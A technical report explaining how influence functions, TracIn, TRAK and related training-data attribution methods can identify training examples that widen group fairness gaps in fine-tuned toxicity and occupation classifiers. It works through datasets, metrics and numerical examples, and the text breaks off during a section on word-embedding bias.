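# Using training-data attribution to reduce unfairness in fine-tuned language models

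## How fine-tuned text models come to treat groups differently

Training-data attribution estimates how much each training example contributed to a trained model's behaviour. One of its uses is to reduce unfairness. If a classifier makes more errors on text about one group than about another, a developer can use attribution to rank the training examples by their apparent contribution to the difference, then delete the worst of them, give them less weight or change their labels. Most of the models in this work are fine-tuned language models, such as the classifiers that websites use to screen comments for abuse. The sensitive attribute is the group membership across which researchers compare a model's behaviour, such as gender, race or religion. A group gap is a difference between two groups in some rate, such as the share of harmless comments that the model flags as toxic.

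### Fine-tuning

A language model first goes through pre-training on a large body of unlabelled text. Fine-tuning continues the training on a much smaller set of labelled examples for one task. Kennedy, Jin and colleagues (2020), in *Contextualizing Hate Speech Classifiers with Post-hoc Explanation*, describe the usual arrangement for BERT, a model that Google released in 2018. A special marker goes in front of the text and the whole sequence passes through the model's layers. The vector that the last layer produces at the marker's position then enters one added linear layer, which outputs a score for each class. Training adjusts the model's weights θ to minimise the average loss over the n labelled examples:

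$$\hat{\theta} = \arg\min_{\theta} \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(x_i, y_i; \theta)$$

Here x is a text, y is its label, and ℓ is a penalty that grows as the model assigns less probability to the correct label. A few passes over the data are usually enough. In *Your fairness may vary*, Baldini, Wei and colleagues (2021) used one to three passes to fine-tune more than a dozen models, with 12 million to 400 million parameters, to detect toxic text.

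Every example has the same weight in this average, 1/n. A group that makes up 4% of the examples gets 4% of the weight, so a model can do badly on that group with little effect on the average.

### Three datasets

Jigsaw, a unit of Google, published two collections of online comments with easily confused names. The Jigsaw toxicity dataset contains comments from the talk pages where Wikipedia editors discuss articles. Human raters marked each comment as toxic if it was rude or unreasonable enough to drive people out of a discussion, and as non-toxic otherwise. The comments aren't labeled by group, so researchers search the text for identity words such as "gay" or "Muslim".

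CivilComments is the larger collection, and some papers, including Baldini and colleagues', call it "Jigsaw" too. Its comments were posted on about 50 English-language news sites between 2015 and 2017, according to the TensorFlow dataset catalogue. Borkan, Dixon and colleagues released 1.8 million of them with toxicity labels in *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (2019). For 450,000 of these, raters also recorded which genders, religions, ethnicities and other identities the comment mentions. The toxicity score is the fraction of raters who found the comment toxic, and most studies turn it into a yes-or-no label with a cutoff of one half. A widely used version comes from *WILDS* (2020), a benchmark for testing models under shifts in their data, which fixes the training and test sets and groups the identity annotations into eight categories.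 These annotations describe the people a comment is about, and the data doesn't identify who wrote it.

For *Bias in Bios*, De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019) collected 397,340 online biographies of people in 28 occupations, from 118,400 professors down to 1,406 rappers. The model has to predict each person's occupation from the biography without its first sentence, which names the occupation. They inferred gender from the pronouns in the text, which limits the comparison to men and women.

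### How training data produces unequal errors

The word "gay" occurs in 868 of the 159,686 comments in the Jigsaw data. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2020) report in *Demographics Should Not Be the Reason of Toxicity* that 57.4% of those 868 comments are toxic, compared with 9.6% of all comments. A classifier based only on whether a comment contains this word would make the fewest training errors by flagging every comment that does. A real model also processes the rest of the sentence and could learn to distinguish an insult from a self-description, but only if the training set contains enough harmless uses that flagging them all would cause many errors. Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017) found in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* that early classifiers trained on Wikipedia comments gave high toxicity scores to sentences like "I am a gay man".

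They then tested whether the imbalance was the cause. They added 4,620 passages from Wikipedia articles that contained the over-represented identity words and were presumed harmless. This was enough to restore the ordinary share of toxic comments at each comment length. A control model got 4,620 passages picked at random. On sentences built from templates, the chance that the model scored a toxic sentence above a harmless one rose from 0.952 to 0.960 with the chosen passages and fell to 0.946 with the random ones. Performance on ordinary comments barely changed. The gain is small, and the models were convolutional networks, an older design than today's language models. But because the random passages didn't help, extra data alone can't explain the gain.

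Fine-tuned BERT has the same weakness. Kennedy and colleagues trained it on posts from the social network Gab, then ran it on 12,500 *New York Times* articles that contained group words and, they assumed, no hate speech. It flagged more than a fifth of them as hate speech. Deleting the group words from all texts reduced the share flagged to about a tenth, but the share of real hate speech that the model detected also fell, from 66.8% to 60.1%.

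CivilComments allows a comparison across identities. The table shows the group sizes in the *WILDS* test set, from which the toxic share can be calculated, and the accuracy of DistilBERT, a compact version of BERT. The model's training balanced its losses on toxic and harmless comments.

| Identity mentioned | Harmless comments | Share toxic | Accuracy on harmless comments | Accuracy on toxic comments |
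|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 3,335 | 31.5% | 72.2% | 79.6% |
| White | 5,723 | 28.2% | 73.4% | 78.8% |
| LGBTQ | 3,210 | 27.5% | 76.0% | 73.7% |
| Muslim | 5,355 | 23.3% | 80.7% | 72.1% |
| Male | 12,092 | 15.4% | 88.4% | 75.1% |
| Other religions | 2,980 | 14.9% | 87.4% | 72.0% |
| Female | 14,179 | 13.8% | 90.0% | 73.7% |
| Christian | 12,101 | 9.4% | 92.6% | 69.2% |

With one small exception, the model flags harmless comments about an identity more often when a larger share of all comments about that identity are toxic. The shares of toxic comments are similar in the training set. This pattern across eight overlapping groups is not enough to establish a cause, and *WILDS* suggests that comments about some identities may instead be harder to judge.

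A shortage of examples also contributes. Dixon and colleagues point out that when a word appears in too few examples with varied contexts, the training loss does not penalise a crude generalisation. Comments mentioning Black identity make up less than 4% of the *WILDS* training data. Baldini and colleagues found that larger fine-tuning sets could keep improving fairness after accuracy stopped rising, though this depended on the dataset. But group size does not explain the order in the table. "Other religions" has the fewest harmless comments, and the model gets 87.4% of them right. It does much worse on those mentioning White identity, which are nearly twice as numerous.

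Biased labels are harder to detect. If raters tend to call blunt but harmless comments about one group toxic, a model that learns its task perfectly will reproduce the tendency. If the same raters labelled the test set, those predictions will count as correct, and the measured gap between groups will be too small. *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (2022) examines how raters' identities affect their toxicity labels, using 25,500 relabelled CivilComments texts.

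The labels in Bias in Bios are mostly right, but models trained on it still recognise women and men at different rates. Women are 14.6% of the surgeons in the test set. A simple word-count classifier recognised 71% of the male surgeons and 54.5% of the female ones, so women made up only 11.6% of the surgeons it correctly identified. Across the 28 occupations, the gap between women's and men's recognition rates correlated with the share of women at 0.82 to 0.86, depending on how the model represented the text. Deleting names and pronouns lowered the correlation only to between 0.71 and 0.74, because other words, such as "husband", also reveal gender. These were models from 2019, but *Downstream bias mitigation is all you need* (2024) describes the same shortfall for female surgeons after fine-tuning a language model. This bias is harder to address with methods that look for harmful examples,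 because it comes from an imbalance in the whole collection rather than from any individual biography.

### Measuring the gap

Let Y be the true label and Ŷ the model's prediction, with 1 for the positive class (toxic, say) and 0 for the other, and let A be the group, a or b. The demographic parity gap ignores the true label and compares how often the model predicts the positive class:

$$\text{DP gap} = \left| P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=a) - P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=b) \right|$$

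The true-positive rate (TPR) of a group is the share of its positive examples that the model recognises, and the false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of its negative examples that the model wrongly marks as positive:

$$\text{TPR}_a = P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=1, A=a), \qquad \text{FPR}_a = P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=0, A=a)$$

The equalised odds gap adds up the differences in the two rates:

$$\text{EO gap} = |\text{TPR}_a - \text{TPR}_b| + |\text{FPR}_a - \text{FPR}_b|$$

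Some studies take the larger of the two differences, as Baldini and colleagues do, or their average, so figures from different papers may not be comparable. Worst-group accuracy splits the test set by group and by true label and reports the lowest accuracy among the parts:

$$\text{WGA} = \min_{g,\,y} P(\hat{Y}=y \mid Y=y, A=g)$$

Suppose a test set holds 200 harmless comments that mention a religion and 800 that do not. The classifier flags 40 of the 200 (20%) and 64 of the 800 (8%), a false-positive gap of 12 points. These numbers are invented, but the ratio between the two rates is realistic. Reichert, Qiu and Bayrooti (2019), in *Reading Between the Demographic Lines*, found false-positive rates two to three times higher for CivilComments texts that mention an identity than for those that do not.

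The other measures need toxic comments as well. Suppose the test set also includes 100 toxic comments about religion, of which the classifier catches 90, and 200 toxic comments on other subjects, of which it catches 170. The true-positive rates are then 90% and 85%. Adding this 5-point gap to the 12-point gap in false-positive rates gives an equalised odds gap of 17 points. Overall, the classifier flags 130 of 300 comments about religion (43.3%) and 234 of 1,000 others (23.4%), a demographic parity gap of 19.9 points. A perfect classifier would still have a gap of 13.3 points on this test set, because a third of the comments about religion are toxic and only a fifth of the rest are. Worst-group accuracy is 80%, for harmless comments about religion, compared with 88.9% accuracy on all comments.

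A gap can also close because the model gets worse. Clearing 24 of the 40 wrongly flagged comments about religion would bring the false-positive gap to zero, but so would flagging another 96 harmless comments about other topics. Zhang and colleagues note that a model which gives every comment the same prediction has no gap in error rates but is useless. On CivilComments, where 8% of comments are toxic, a model that flags nothing is 92% accurate, but its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracies on the two classes) is 50%, no better than chance.

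The type of error also matters. Baldini and colleagues write that toxic comments a classifier misses may leave people feeling threatened, while false positives can amount to censorship of the groups that are already least heard.

Measured gaps on real data are large. In 2020 the standard DistilBERT model in *WILDS* reached 92.2% accuracy on average and 56.0% on its worst group. *A New Generation of Perspective API* (2022) reports 94.2% on average and 82.6% on the worst group for a newer model from Jigsaw. However, it compares eight identity groups without splitting them by label, so a low rate of missed abuse can hide a high false-positive rate. In *Fisher-Glass Learning* (November 2026), a classifier still correctly classified only 44.0% of harmless comments mentioning Black identity and 60.1% of those mentioning Muslims.

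Switching to a general-purpose model does not remove the unequal treatment either. *Bridging Fairness and Explainability* (Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues, 2025) compared a fine-tuned BERT with Qwen3-4B, a chat-style model prompted without fine-tuning. Both models' errors differed across Christian, Muslim and Jewish identities. With BERT, the groups differed mainly in how much abuse the model missed, while with Qwen3-4B they differed mainly in how many harmless comments it flagged.

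### The argument for curating data by attribution

If the data produces the gap, changing the data should reduce it. One recent method, *IFFair* (2025), estimates each example's influence on the groups and reweights the training set to even out the difference. The argument for such methods has four premises.

1. **Particular examples drive the gap.** The experiment of Dixon and colleagues supports a weaker claim, that the make-up of the training set matters. Bias in Bios suggests that the cause can be spread thinly over thousands of unremarkable texts. Some of the gap may not come from the examples at all: Baldini and colleagues found that fairness could vary even more than accuracy between training runs that differed only in their random starting point.

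2. **Scores can find those examples.** The usual tool is the influence score, an estimate of how a chosen quantity would change if one training example counted for slightly more in training. The scores have to pick out better candidates than chance would, which calls for a random-removal baseline: the same number of examples, deleted at random.

3. **Retraining without those examples, or with less weight on them, narrows the gap.** An accurate score for one example does not guarantee this. Deleting thousands at once is a much larger change than the one the score describes, and the retrained model may find another shortcut in what remains.

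4. **The cost is acceptable.** Overall accuracy is one part of the cost, and harm to other groups is another. When *WILDS* rebalanced training around mentions of Black identity, accuracy on those comments rose slightly and accuracy on harmless LGBTQ comments fell. In the simulations of *Reweighting is not Harmless* (2026), reweighting could shift errors onto smaller groups in which the positive label was more common.

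## Estimating the influence of one training example

The most direct way to find out what a training example contributes is to train the model twice, once with the example and once without it, and compare the results. Let zᵢ be the example, a text with its label, and let f(θ) be the quantity of interest, such as the model's loss on a particular harmless comment. The effect of the example is

$$\Delta_i = f(\hat{\theta}) - f(\hat{\theta}_{-i})$$

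where θ̂ stands for the weights after training on all n examples and θ̂₋ᵢ for the weights after training on the other n − 1. This is leave-one-out retraining. A positive Δᵢ means that the example raised the quantity.

### The trouble with retraining

Scoring a whole dataset this way takes one training run per example. If fine-tuning a classifier on the 159,686 comments in the Jigsaw data took ten minutes, retraining it with each comment left out in turn would take about three years on one processor.

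The comparison is also noisy. Two runs on the same data with different random seeds produce different models, and the difference between them can be larger than the effect of one comment. *TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023) averaged the outputs of five models trained on each version of the data. *dattri-LLM* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) removed the randomness by replaying a single short training run with the same batches, leaving out one of its 512 text sequences each time. Even in this small setup, it tested only 50 of the sequences.

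Near-duplicates cause a different problem, which more computing power wouldn't solve. Suppose a classifier learns to associate a religion with abuse from twenty almost identical comments. Deleting one changes very little because nineteen remain, so each comment appears harmless even though together they have a large effect. *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (Pruthi, Liu and colleagues, 2020) makes this objection to leave-one-out comparisons in general, and it applies equally to formulas that estimate their result.

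### Deriving the influence function

The influence function is such a formula. It comes from robust statistics, and Koh and Liang introduced it to deep learning in 2017. It replaces deletion with a slight increase in one example's weight in the training loss.

The derivation uses two ideas from calculus, the gradient and the Hessian. The gradient of a quantity, written ∇, is a list with one number for each weight in the model, showing how fast the quantity rises as that weight increases. The Hessian, H, is a square table showing how each entry in the gradient changes as each weight changes, which describes the curvature of the loss. The higher the curvature, the more the loss rises when the weights move a given distance from the minimum.

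Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, write out the formula for fine-tuning. Start with the average training loss and add a small extra weight ε on example zᵢ:

$$\hat{\theta}(\epsilon) = \arg\min_{\theta} \left[ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \ell(z_j;\theta) + \epsilon\,\ell(z_i;\theta) \right]$$

Ordinary training has ε = 0. Setting ε = 1/n is equivalent to adding a second copy of the example, and setting ε = −1/n is equivalent to deleting it.

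At a minimum the gradient is zero. Writing J for the average training loss, this gives

$$\nabla J(\hat{\theta}(\epsilon)) + \epsilon\,\nabla \ell(z_i;\hat{\theta}(\epsilon)) = 0$$

This equation has to stay true as ε changes, so the derivative of its left side with respect to ε is also zero. At ε = 0 the derivative is

$$H\,\frac{d\hat{\theta}}{d\epsilon} + \nabla \ell(z_i;\hat{\theta}) = 0 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \frac{d\hat{\theta}}{d\epsilon} = -H^{-1}\,\nabla \ell(z_i;\hat{\theta})$$

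The weights therefore move in the direction that lowers the loss on zᵢ, further where the training loss is flat and less far where it is steeply curved. The last step is the chain rule, which turns the movement of the weights into a change in f:

$$I_f(z_i) = \frac{d f(\hat{\theta}(\epsilon))}{d\epsilon}\bigg|_{\epsilon=0} = -\nabla f(\hat{\theta})^{\top} H^{-1}\,\nabla \ell(z_i;\hat{\theta})$$

This number is the influence score. In this report, a positive score means that giving the example more weight raises f, so deleting the example should lower f by about I_f(zᵢ)/n. If f is a loss or a group gap, the examples with high positive scores are the harmful ones. Some papers use the opposite sign. Pruthi and colleagues, for instance, give a positive score to an example that reduces the loss.

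For example, suppose a model has a single weight θ, its loss on a number x is ½(θ − x)², and its training data are 1, 2, 3 and 10. The best θ is the average, 4, and the curvature is 1. The gradient of the loss on the last example is 4 − 10 = −6, so its influence on θ is +6. Deleting it should change θ by −6/4, from 4 to 2.5, but retraining on 1, 2 and 3 gives 2. The estimated change has the right sign but is too small, because the formula takes the effect of slightly reducing the example's share of the loss and scales it linearly to full removal. In a dataset of 100 numbers, the estimate for an example at the same distance from the average would be only 1% too small.

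The quantity f can be anything that changes smoothly with the weights, including a smooth version of a group gap. A count of errors doesn't qualify because a tiny change in the weights usually leaves every prediction the same, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. Luo and colleagues studied which training examples affect how often a model declines unanswerable questions. They could not differentiate that rate, so they used the average log-probability of suitable replies to 300 such questions.

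Computing the product of ∇f and H⁻¹ first saves a great deal of work, because it is the same for every training example. This computationally heavy step is needed only once per quantity. Each example then needs only its own gradient and its dot product with the shared result (multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results).

### The assumptions behind the formula

The derivation assumes that training reached a minimum and that there is only one. Fine-tuning usually stops after a few passes, and a network with millions of weights has many settings that fit the data about equally well. The Hessian can then have directions with zero or negative curvature, so its inverse either does not exist or reverses the sign of some contributions. Researchers usually substitute a related matrix that cannot have negative curvature and add a small constant λ to its diagonal, a step called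 damping.

After these changes, the score estimates how the trained model would respond to extra weight on one example if its weights and its predictions on the training data had to stay close to what they are now. For this reason, *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), which traces grammatical preferences to training sentences, does not treat its scores as direct predictions of how retraining without a given sentence would change the model.

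The other obstacle is the size of the Hessian. Many developers now fine-tune with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which leaves the original weights fixed and trains small matrices added to them. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained 129.9 million such weights in Qwen3.5-4B, which has about four billion weights in all. A Hessian for the added weights alone would have about 17 quadrillion entries.

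Training fewer weights makes the problem easier. In *Influence Functions for Preference Dataset Pruning* (2025), LoRA trained only 0.12% of the weights of Llama-3.2-1B, about 1.2 million. The calculation also avoids inverting the Hessian H by solving (H + λI)x = ∇f for x, which takes only repeated products of H with a vector. Because LoRA leaves all the other weights unchanged, restricting the calculation to the added ones leaves out no trained weights. For a fully fine-tuned model, leaving out layers is a further approximation. Pruthi and colleagues had to make it for an image classifier because computing the Hessian was feasible only for the last layer.

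### EK-FAC

EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature) keeps all the layers but simplifies the curvature. It treats each layer separately, as if a change in one layer had no effect on the curvature of another.

Within a layer, the gradient has a convenient structure. For each token (a word or part of a word), it is the product of two vectors: the layer's input a and the gradient g of the loss with respect to the layer's output. EK-FAC records how the entries of a vary together in one matrix, A, and does the same for g in another, G. It then approximates the layer's curvature by combining the two:

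$$H_{\text{layer}} \approx A \otimes G$$

The symbol ⊗ stands for the Kronecker product, which multiplies every entry of A by the whole of G. Inverting A and G separately is enough to invert the result. A layer with 768 inputs and 768 outputs has 589,824 weights, so its exact curvature matrix would have 348 billion entries, while A and G together have about 1.2 million.

The eigenvalue correction improves on this with a second pass over the data. A and G define a set of directions in which the layer's weights can move, and the second pass measures the average curvature along each direction instead of inferring it from the two matrices. EK-FAC still omits interactions between layers and much of the dependence between a layer's inputs and its gradients. Luo and colleagues use EK-FAC for all their influence scores.

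### Gradient similarity and TracIn

A more drastic simplification drops the curvature. The score is then the negative dot product of two gradients, −∇f · ∇ℓ(zᵢ). One step of gradient descent on zᵢ with step size η changes the weights by −η∇ℓ(zᵢ), and so changes f by about η times this score. The drawback is that the score treats every direction equally, including those in which the rest of the training data would keep the weights from moving much.

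Examples with large gradients, such as mislabelled or unusual texts, tend to get extreme scores whatever quantity is being attributed. Cosine similarity corrects for this by dividing the dot product by the lengths of both gradients. The score then depends only on the gradients' directions, so a text that barely affected training can rank as high as one that affected it strongly.

The gradients are also hard to store. With 129.9 million trained weights, one gradient takes up about half a gigabyte, and the gradients of all the Jigsaw comments would fill 83 terabytes. Random projection shortens each gradient by multiplying it by a fixed random matrix, and the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma guarantees that dot products stay approximately the same. At 4,000 numbers per comment, the collection would fit into 2.6 gigabytes. *When unlearning is free* (2025) describes a widely used method of this type,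 LESS, which stores projected LoRA gradients and compares them by similarity.

Influence functions and the simplest form of gradient similarity use only the finished model's gradients, which can be misleading. For the usual training loss, an example's gradient contains the factor 1 − p, where p is the probability that the model assigns to the correct answer. Other things being equal, an example with p = 0.99 has a gradient one tenth as long as an example with p = 0.90. A comment that strongly shaped the model early in training can therefore score near zero once the model has learned it. Yu and colleagues found that removing this factor made it easier to identify the documents from which a model had learned a fact.

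In its ideal form, TracIn records the loss on a test example before and after each training step and credits the change to the training example used in that step. These credits add up exactly to the total fall in the loss during training. In practice, however, each step uses many examples, and the ideal form cannot divide the credit among them. It also requires developers to choose the test examples before training starts.

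The practical version uses checkpoints, copies of the weights saved during training, and adds up gradient products across them. With the sign convention used here, it is

$$\text{TracIn}_f(z_i) = -\sum_{k} \eta_k\, \nabla f(\theta_k)^{\top}\, \nabla \ell(z_i;\theta_k)$$

where θₖ are the weights at checkpoint k and ηₖ is the step size at that stage. Near-duplicates each get a share of the credit, which avoids the problem with the twenty comments. The choice of checkpoints matters: Pruthi and colleagues got more information from periods when the loss was falling quickly than from evenly spaced checkpoints.

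TracIn measures the immediate effect of each training step and ignores how later training changes that effect. If the model learns a bad association in the first pass and unlearns it in the second, the example that caused the association keeps its score. The formula also assumes plain gradient descent, but most language models are trained with Adam or AdamW, which rescale the step for each weight. Pruthi and colleagues note that other optimisers require a modified formula.

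### Datamodels and TRAK

Datamodels return to actual retraining, but with many examples missing at once. The developer draws a large number of random subsets of the training data, trains a model on each and records f every time. A linear regression then predicts f from the list of examples that were present:

$$f(\hat{\theta}(S)) \approx \sum_{i \in S} \beta_i$$

The coefficient βᵢ is the score of example i. The method needs no gradients, so f can be an error count or the group gap. Each training run also provides information about every example, whereas a leave-one-out run tests only one. But the regression still assumes that the effects of examples add up. Park and colleagues also write that accurate scores may take tens or hundreds of thousands of training runs. At ten minutes each, 10,000 runs would take 69 days on one processor.

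Park and colleagues designed TRAK to get similar scores from a handful of models. It has five steps.

1. Replace the model's output with a straight-line approximation around the trained weights. The output is the log-odds of the correct class, log(p/(1 − p)). This turns the network into a logistic regression, a standard statistical model, whose inputs are the network's gradients.
2. Shorten the gradients by random projection.
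3. Apply a formula that statisticians already had for the effect of leaving one example out of a logistic regression. In simplified form, the scores for a test example z are

$$\tau(z) = \phi(z)^{\top} (\Phi^{\top}\Phi)^{-1} \Phi^{\top} Q$$

Here φ(z) is the projected gradient for z, and the rows of Φ are the projected gradients of the training examples. Q contains the factor 1 − p for each training example, and ΦᵀΦ replaces the Hessian.

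4. Repeat the calculation for several models, each trained on a different random subset, and average the results. This reduces the noise from random seeds.
5. Shrink all scores towards zero and set the smallest to exactly zero, on the assumption that only a few training examples matter for any one prediction.

A positive TRAK score means the training example raises the log-odds, which matches the convention used here. In 2023 tests on image classifiers and on a BERT model fine-tuned to judge whether a sentence answers a question, TRAK could match datamodels and run 100 to 1,000 times faster. TRAK depends on the straight-line approximation, which fails if removing examples would make the network learn different features.

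### What is practical in 2026

Yu and colleagues timed several of these methods on their LoRA-tuned Qwen3.5-4B, using a single Nvidia A100 GPU. The table gives the hours each method needed to score training documents of roughly 240 tokens. It includes LoGra, which projects each layer's gradient before correcting for curvature.

| Method | 500 documents | 5,000 documents |
|---|---|---|
| TRAK, one model | 0.33 | 2.65 |
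| LoGra and three related methods | 0.38 | 3.3 (estimate) |
| TracIn, eight checkpoints | 3.2 | 28 |
| EK-FAC, with unprojected gradients | 2.9 | 30 (estimate) |

The hours are upper bounds for a fairness analysis, which may need scores for only one quantity. Each job here scored the documents for 200 test questions, once with each of two losses. Time grows roughly in proportion to the number of documents, so at the same rates a dataset as large as Jigsaw's would take about three and a half days with TRAK and about 39 days with EK-FAC.

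Projection and better software reduce this greatly. Liu and colleagues measured EK-FAC with projected gradients on Qwen2.5-7B, using a single test sequence and four H200 processors, which are a newer type. Their library scored 84 training sequences per second, each 512 tokens long. At that speed, 159,686 sequences would take about half an hour. With a 110-billion-parameter model, the rate was 5.6 per second, so the same number would take about eight hours.

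They also tested models in which training had changed every weight. For OLMo-3-7B, an open model with seven billion weights, scoring 512 short sequences against 64 test sequences took 57 minutes with full EK-FAC and just over two minutes with the projected version. Peak memory fell from 139 to 40 gigabytes. The projected scores agreed less well with leave-one-out replays than full EK-FAC did on this model, but slightly better on the much smaller GPT-2. MAGIC, a more exact method that differentiates through the entire training run, worked on GPT-2 but needed more than a processor's 183 gigabytes of memory for a model with 1.5 billion weights.

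Gradient similarity, single-model TRAK and projected EK-FAC are all practical for a language model with one to seven billion weights, whether the developer trained it with LoRA or in full. TracIn is practical if the dataset is small or a few checkpoints are enough. Datamodels are practical only for small classifiers that train in minutes, and leave-one-out retraining is useful mainly for checking a few dozen scores.

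Most of these tools run after training and need one or two additional passes over the data. *Traceprop* (Nautiyal, 2026) avoids the extra passes by saving projected gradients and curvature statistics while the model trains. This lengthened LoRA fine-tuning by 2.6% for a model with one billion weights and by 11.3% for one with 6.9 billion. A developer has to turn on the recording before fine-tuning begins, so the method can't help with a model that is already in use.

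## Influence on the gap between groups

Fairness influence is the influence score for a group gap instead of a loss. Writing G for the gap, the score of training example zᵢ is

$$I_G(z_i) = -\nabla G(\hat{\theta})^{\top} H^{-1}\,\nabla \ell(z_i;\hat{\theta})$$

The last factor is still the gradient of the ordinary training loss, because the model learned from that loss. A positive score means the example widens the gap, and deleting it should narrow the gap by about I_G(zᵢ)/n. *Fair Infinitesimal Jackknife* (Sattigeri, Ghosh and colleagues, 2022) uses this formula for the demographic parity and equalised odds gaps, and *On the Cause of Unfairness* (Yao and Liu, 2023) also uses it.

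### Replacing decisions with average scores

A false-positive rate is a count of yes-or-no decisions, such as whether a comment's toxicity probability is above one half. Like any error count, it has a gradient of zero almost everywhere, so it can't take the place of G in the formula. The usual solution is to average the probabilities themselves. For harmless comments in groups a and b, the smooth false-positive gap is

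$$G(\theta) = \left| \frac{1}{n_a}\sum_{j \in a} p(x_j;\theta) - \frac{1}{n_b}\sum_{j \in b} p(x_j;\theta) \right|$$

where p is the probability that the model assigns to "toxic", and n_a and n_b are the numbers of harmless comments in the two groups. Including the toxic comments as well gives a smooth demographic parity gap.

The smooth gap can differ greatly from the real one. Suppose a classifier gives half of the harmless comments about a religion a score of 0.6 and the other half a score of 0, while every other harmless comment gets 0.3. Both groups average 0.3, so the smooth gap is zero, but the classifier flags 50% of the harmless comments about the religion and none of the others.

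The mismatch is smaller when the scores are close to 0 or 1. Khatti, Robinson and Curtis (2025), in *Fair Supervised Learning Through Constraints on Smooth Nonconvex Unfairness-Measure Surrogates*, state that for demographic parity the real gap is at most ε + γ if every score is within γ of 0 or 1 and the smooth gap is at most ε. The worst case is in fact slightly larger, (ε + γ)/(1 − γ). For example, one in every nine comments about a religion could score 0.9 and the other eight 0, while all comments not about that religion score 0.1. Then γ is 0.1 and the smooth gap is zero, but the real gap is 11.1 percentage points.

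Some researchers, including Yao and Liu, average a score that has no upper limit. Yao and Liu use the log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), which is 6.9 for a probability of 0.999 and 0.4 for 0.6. A confidently flagged comment therefore counts 17 times as much as a barely flagged one, although each is a single flag. In *Understanding Fairness Surrogate Functions in Algorithmic Fairness*, Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2023) found that unbounded scores tend to produce the largest mismatches, and traced the problem to examples far from the decision threshold.

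Averaging probabilities has the opposite weakness, in that the classifier's most confident mistakes have little effect on the scores. A probability near 0 or 1 barely moves when the log-odds change, so a harmless comment wrongly flagged at 0.99 contributes about one twenty-fifth as much to the gradient as a similar comment at 0.5. The scores therefore mostly reflect borderline comments.

### Where to measure the gap

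Researchers usually measure G on a validation set of labelled examples kept out of training. A fine-tuned model may fit its training comments so closely that it makes few errors on any group, which makes the gap look smaller than it is on new text. Sattigeri and colleagues could also measure the gap on the training data, but they got better results with a validation set.

A validation set also saves annotation work, because the formula requires group membership only for the examples used to compute G. Training examples need only their text and toxicity label, so even the 1.35 million CivilComments texts without identity annotations can be scored.

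The scores are noisy if the validation set is small. In the invented test set from the first section, with 200 harmless comments about religion and 800 others, the 12-point gap has a standard error of about 3 points from sampling alone. The ranking of training examples depends partly on which 200 comments were in the set, so the developer needs separate test data to check the final gap.

Wrong labels in the evaluation data add to the problem. Adebayo, Hall and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying and mitigating the impact of label errors on model disparity metrics*, flipped up to 30% of the test labels at random while keeping each model fixed. In every dataset, calibration error (the mismatch between predicted probabilities and actual frequencies) changed proportionally more for the smallest group than for the largest. A demographic parity gap avoids this source of error because it doesn't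 use the test labels.

The term "influence function" has another use in fairness research. Wang, Ustun and Calmon (2019), in *Repairing without Retraining*, hold the classifier fixed and estimate how the gap changes when the evaluation population includes more or fewer people of a certain kind. Their method helps a hospital or bank that has bought a classifier and can't see its training data, but it doesn't identify which training examples caused the gap.

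### A worked example

Suppose a model has two weights, 1,000 training examples and a smooth false-positive gap of 0.12. The gap's gradient is (2, −1), so raising the first weight widens the gap and raising the second narrows it. The Hessian is diagonal with entries 4 and 1, which means that the training loss resists changes in the first weight more strongly. The shared part of the calculation is

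$$H^{-1}\nabla G = \left(\tfrac{2}{4},\ \tfrac{-1}{1}\right) = (0.5,\ -1)$$

The fairness influence of an example is minus the dot product of this result with the example's own gradient.

| Training example | Gradient of its loss | Fairness influence | Predicted gap after deleting 20 like it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (−1, 0.2) | −(−0.5 − 0.2) = +0.7 | 0.12 − 20 × 0.7/1,000 = 0.106 |
| B | (0.4, 0.2) | −(0.2 − 0.2) = 0 | 0.12 |
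| C | (0.6, −0.3) | −(0.3 + 0.3) = −0.6 | 0.12 + 20 × 0.6/1,000 = 0.132 |

Training on B lowers both weights, but their effects on the gap cancel out. Gradient similarity, which leaves out the curvature, would give B a score of −0.6, the sign for an example that narrows the gap, even though B does not narrow it.

Removing 20 examples like A should cut the gap by 0.014, or 1.4 points, which is the sum of their individual predicted effects. At that rate, closing the gap completely would take about 171 deletions, or 17% of the training set. The linear estimate is made at the original weights, so it may be far off after that many deletions.

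### When the favoured group changes

The gap is an absolute value. Let D be the signed difference, group a's average score minus group b's, so that G = |D|. Then

$$\nabla G = \operatorname{sign}(D)\,\nabla D$$

If D changes sign, every fairness influence changes sign with it. In the example, deleting 250 examples like A would take D from 0.12 to −0.055. The classifier would then treat group b worse by 5.5 points, and the remaining examples like A would narrow the gap. A developer who kept deleting from the original list would widen the new gap.

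Wang, Wang and Liu (2022) note in *Understanding Instance-Level Impact of Fairness Constraints* that the sign can flip after a single optimisation step. Deleting examples in small batches and recalculating the scores after each batch reduces this risk. The absolute value has no gradient at D = 0, but Sattigeri and colleagues point out that this rarely happens in practice.

For the equalised odds gap, the differences in true-positive and false-positive rates each need their own sign. Suppose group a's true-positive rate is 5 points higher than group b's, and its false-positive rate is 5 points lower. Adding the signed differences would give zero, but the equalised odds gap is 10 points.

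### Tracing bias in word embeddings to documents

Researchers in language processing first applied this idea to word embeddings, which represent each word by a fixed list of numbers called a vector. Words that occur in similar contexts get similar vectors. In *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings* (2018), Brunet, Alkalay-Houlihan and colleagues traced gender bias in these vectors to individual documents.

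Their main measure of bias was the Word Embedding Association Test, which compares science words S with arts words T. For each word c, let g(c) be its average similarity to male words minus its average similarity to female words. The bias is

$$B = \frac{\operatorname{mean}_{c \in S}\, g(c) - \operatorname{mean}_{c \in T}\, g(c)}{\operatorname{std}_{c \in S \cup T}\, g(c)}$$

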